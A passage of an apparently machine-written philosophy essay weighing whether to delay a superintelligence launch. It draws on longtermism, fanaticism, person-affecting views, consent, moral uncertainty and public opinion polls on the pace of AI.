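Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for counting future people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first war could rebuild a civilisation that might last for a billion years.

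The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill develop this reasoning in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best option is usually among those with the best effects on the far future. Their most restricted estimate is about 10^14 future lives. On that estimate, one percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of a trillion lives, more than 16,000 times the number of people who die during a one-year delay.

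Their main estimate is far higher, at 10^24 lives, and it shows the chief difficulty with the impersonal case. If a policy lowered extinction risk by one part in 10^15, a change too small for anyone to check, it would save a billion expected lives. On the impersonal view, a planner should therefore accept 60 million certain deaths to carry it out. Philosophers call this fanaticism, because it lets a tiny probability of enormous value outweigh any ordinary good, however certain.

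Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Someone could trade a certain benefit for a 99.9 percent chance of a vastly greater one, then keep making similar trades. Each trade seems sensible, but after 20,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas used this kind of sequence in 2021 to show that there are only three options. A person can accept such gambles, refuse an enormous improvement at some point because it is very slightly less likely, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Ignoring every probability below one in a million doesn't help much either, because a developer could divide a large risk into millions of small steps and ignore the risk of each.

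But the wait in the example cuts the risk by one percentage point, and people wear seat belts against much smaller dangers. Concern about fanaticism is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on a one-in-a-trillion chance, but it doesn't justify ignoring a one-in-a-hundred chance.

### The person-affecting case and the non-identity problem

The computer scientists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive. People who take a person-affecting view add that someone who is never conceived misses nothing. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". On this view, a couple who decide against having a happy child wrong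 nobody, but a patient who dies a year before a cure loses the years they would have lived.

The main trouble with the person-affecting view is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. A year's delay would change where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person, so after a few generations almost no one alive would have existed without the delay. Suppose a hasty AI launch leaves the people of 2200 poor and oppressed, though with lives still just worth living. They can't complain that the haste made them worse off, because with a delay they would never have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, the developer has done nothing bad to them, which is very hard to believe.

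A common repair to the person-affecting view is to compare how well off people would be in each outcome, whoever they turn out to be. Under this version, if people will live in 2200 either way, the developer should prefer the future in which whoever is alive then is happier. The view can still stay neutral about whether anyone lives in 2200. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that even people who reject the impersonal view should care about the far future, because AI could affect how well later generations live as well as whether they exist.

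The philosopher John Broome found a further problem with neutrality. If adding a person with a good life is exactly as good as adding nobody, and adding the same person with a superb life is also exactly as good as adding nobody, then the two lives must be equally good, even though the superb life is better. Defenders answer that "neither better nor worse" need not mean "exactly as good". This avoids the contradiction, but it means that some possible futures can't be ranked against each other, which makes the view harder to use for choosing a launch date.

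### The value of humanity's survival

Some philosophers think extinction would be a special loss, for reasons that don't depend on adding up the lives of possible people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines that you will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after your death. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile and nobody dies early. He argues that in either case much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer or building an institution, would lose its point, because people alive today depend on later generations to give value to their own activities.

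People care about what happens as well as how confident they feel. Parents want their children to outlive them, and they would not be satisfied with a false belief that this will happen. Reducing the risk of extinction can therefore matter to people alive today even if a fall from 10 to 9 percent would hardly change their confidence in the future, and even if sudden extinction would leave nobody to feel that life had become pointless.

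Johann Frick offers a different argument in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a species or a great work of art may be, and that the right response to such a thing is to preserve it. He can therefore oppose extinction without holding that people have a duty to create the largest possible population.

Both arguments make caution more attractive to people who reject the impersonal arithmetic, but neither establishes how many present lives humanity's survival is worth, which remains a matter of judgment. In the harder case, where waiting cuts the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, survival would have to be worth at least 52 billion present lives, or 6.5 times the world's population, to justify the wait. Ryan Greenblatt's figures from the LessWrong debate implied a multiple of about 350. Someone who values survival no more than the lives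 of everyone now alive would launch today.

### Whether a few developers may decide for everyone

Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery leaves out an important feature of surgery, the patient's consent. A developer who launches superintelligence risks the lives of 8 billion people, including many who have refused to accept that risk.

Drivers impose risks on strangers every day without their consent, but those risks are small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and the law sets limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industry may normally impose on members of the public. A launch with a 9 percent risk is 900 times that limit. By this standard the developer may not launch today or next year, so an objection based on consent supports a much longer delay than a comparison of lives saved and lost does.

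The best reply is that nobody can get the consent of 8 billion people to anything, including a delay. The people who die during the wait have not agreed to it, and can object that others gambled with their lives and that the odds for them were worse. At a yearly death rate of about 1.1 percent, which people in rich countries reach in their early sixties, the chance of dying before the launch cancels out the benefit of the lower extinction risk. Younger people gain from the wait, but an 85-year-old, with a yearly death rate of around 9 percent, loses much more than any young person gains.

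This is a problem for those who would settle the matter by comparing individual complaints. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it, and that many small complaints cannot together outweigh a large one. If the developer considers only how each person's chances change, the very old or the very sick have the strongest complaint, which is against waiting. Giving priority to the worse off leads to a similar conclusion.

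If unanimous consent is impossible, a fair procedure is the obvious substitute. Elected governments could set the acceptable risk, and everyone exposed to it could receive part of the gains. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) proposes that everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence should get a share as compensation for the danger. Bostrom notes that those who take part in a successful launch may gain disproportionate profits and glory. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let developers choose the launch date alone, even if their estimates of the risk are honest. Elections are also an imperfect remedy, because children and future people have no vote.

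### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Many people think that killing is worse than failing to save. A surgeon may not kill one healthy person to give five patients the organs they need. Delaying AI lets some people die of cancer, but a failed launch kills people who would otherwise have lived. Someone who counts causing a death as twice as bad as failing to prevent one would compare 160 million for launching with at most 60 million for waiting, and would wait.

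Advocates of speed can answer that a pause actively prevents help. A government that forbids a launch resembles someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns, which most people regard as close to killing. The comparison fits patients whom AI would have saved, but a bystander would be right to stop a lifeguard who could reach the swimmer only by driving a speedboat through a crowd. Likewise, a government has a stronger case for forbidding a launch that would endanger others. That case is weaker if the risk is already small or if the government also blocks safe medical uses of AI.

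The distinction also depends on who chooses the delay. A developer who voluntarily waits only fails to save people, while a government that bans the launch prevents someone else from saving them. A one-year delay could therefore be permissible when the developer chooses it but need a stronger justification when a government imposes it.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

If waiting lowers the risk by one point, the impersonal view and a person-affecting view that counts lives both favour waiting, so a planner doesn't need to choose between them. The planner does have to choose if waiting lowers the risk by only 0.1 points, because the two views then conflict.

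One method treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The planner rates how good each option is on each moral view (its "choiceworthiness"), multiplies each rating by the probability that the view is correct, and adds up the results. Waiting loses 52 million lives on the person-affecting view and gains 100 billion on the impersonal view, assuming 10^14 future lives. Waiting then has the higher expected choiceworthiness if the impersonal view has more than about a 0.05 percent chance of being right.

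That looks like fanaticism again, with an unlikely moral theory in place of an unlikely event. The calculation also assumes that a life has the same value under both theories, but philosophers dispute whether moral theories share a common scale. Some rescale the theories so that each has the same amount at stake across the available options. If there are only two options, the planner then follows whichever theory is more likely to be correct.

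Bostrom suggested another method in 2009, after working on it with Ord. The planner imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and then vote. The proposal with the most votes wins, but to encourage compromise, the delegates act as if each proposal's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes.

Suppose 60 percent of the delegates hold the person-affecting view and 40 percent the impersonal one. If they vote on the 0.1-point case, they launch today. If they can bargain, the impersonal delegates might accept a large programme of medical research with existing AI in return for a year's delay. The person-affecting delegates would agree if the programme saved enough people who would otherwise die during the wait.

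The parliament prevents a view from winning merely because it assigns enormous numbers to its preferred outcome. Its weakness is that the result depends on which proposals the planner puts forward and how the delegates bargain, and there are no agreed rules for either. The parliament is still the more sensible guide here, because governments can usually combine a delay with other policies, and because a planner who follows expected choiceworthiness has to defend an exchange rate between views that nobody knows how to find.

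### What the public thinks about the pace of AI

If consent has to come through politics, public opinion matters. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, 2 percent thought it was too slow and 16 percent were unsure. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64 percent chose "too quickly" and 8 percent "too slowly". Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought development was too fast.

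In a YouGov (2026) poll from the end of May, 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace of AI development was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. If people judged the pace by their own chances of living to see a cure, older adults should be less worried than younger ones. Either they are judging the pace by something else or they don't expect AI to save them. The questions were also about AI in general, so some who answered "too quickly" were probably thinking of jobs or misinformation rather than extinction.

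CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about AI's contribution to science. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies, usually with the strongest objection to each. The voters came from opt-in online panels, so the sample is less reliable than a random one. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent, but preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent.

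*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked AI experts and American voters a question closer to the choice in this section: should people respond to the risks of advanced AI by accelerating progress, maintaining the current rate, slowing down or pausing indefinitely? The voters favoured slower development than the experts did, but the question didn't mention any deaths that a slower pace might cause.

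*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) examined more directly how people compare deaths now with the loss of humanity's future. It adapted Parfit's test for 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, who ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these from best to worst in that order then judged whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two.

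| What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23 percent | 19 percent |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47 percent | 29 percent |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 percent | 39 percent |
| Survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77 percent | 67 percent |

The figures are the shares of participants who saw a greater difference between 80 percent dying and everyone dying than between no one dying and 80 percent dying. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. A participant who counts lives must therefore value humanity's future at more than 4.8 billion present lives to judge the second difference greater. That threshold is less than a tenth of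 the value that would justify waiting a year in the 0.1-point case, so even participants who found extinction uniquely bad might prefer to launch.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, and the median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent. But they thought the chance would have to be around 30 percent before prevention became the highest priority, and arguments did little to change their judgments of how important prevention was. None of these surveys asked people to choose between an earlier cure for themselves or their parents and a lower chance that everyone dies.
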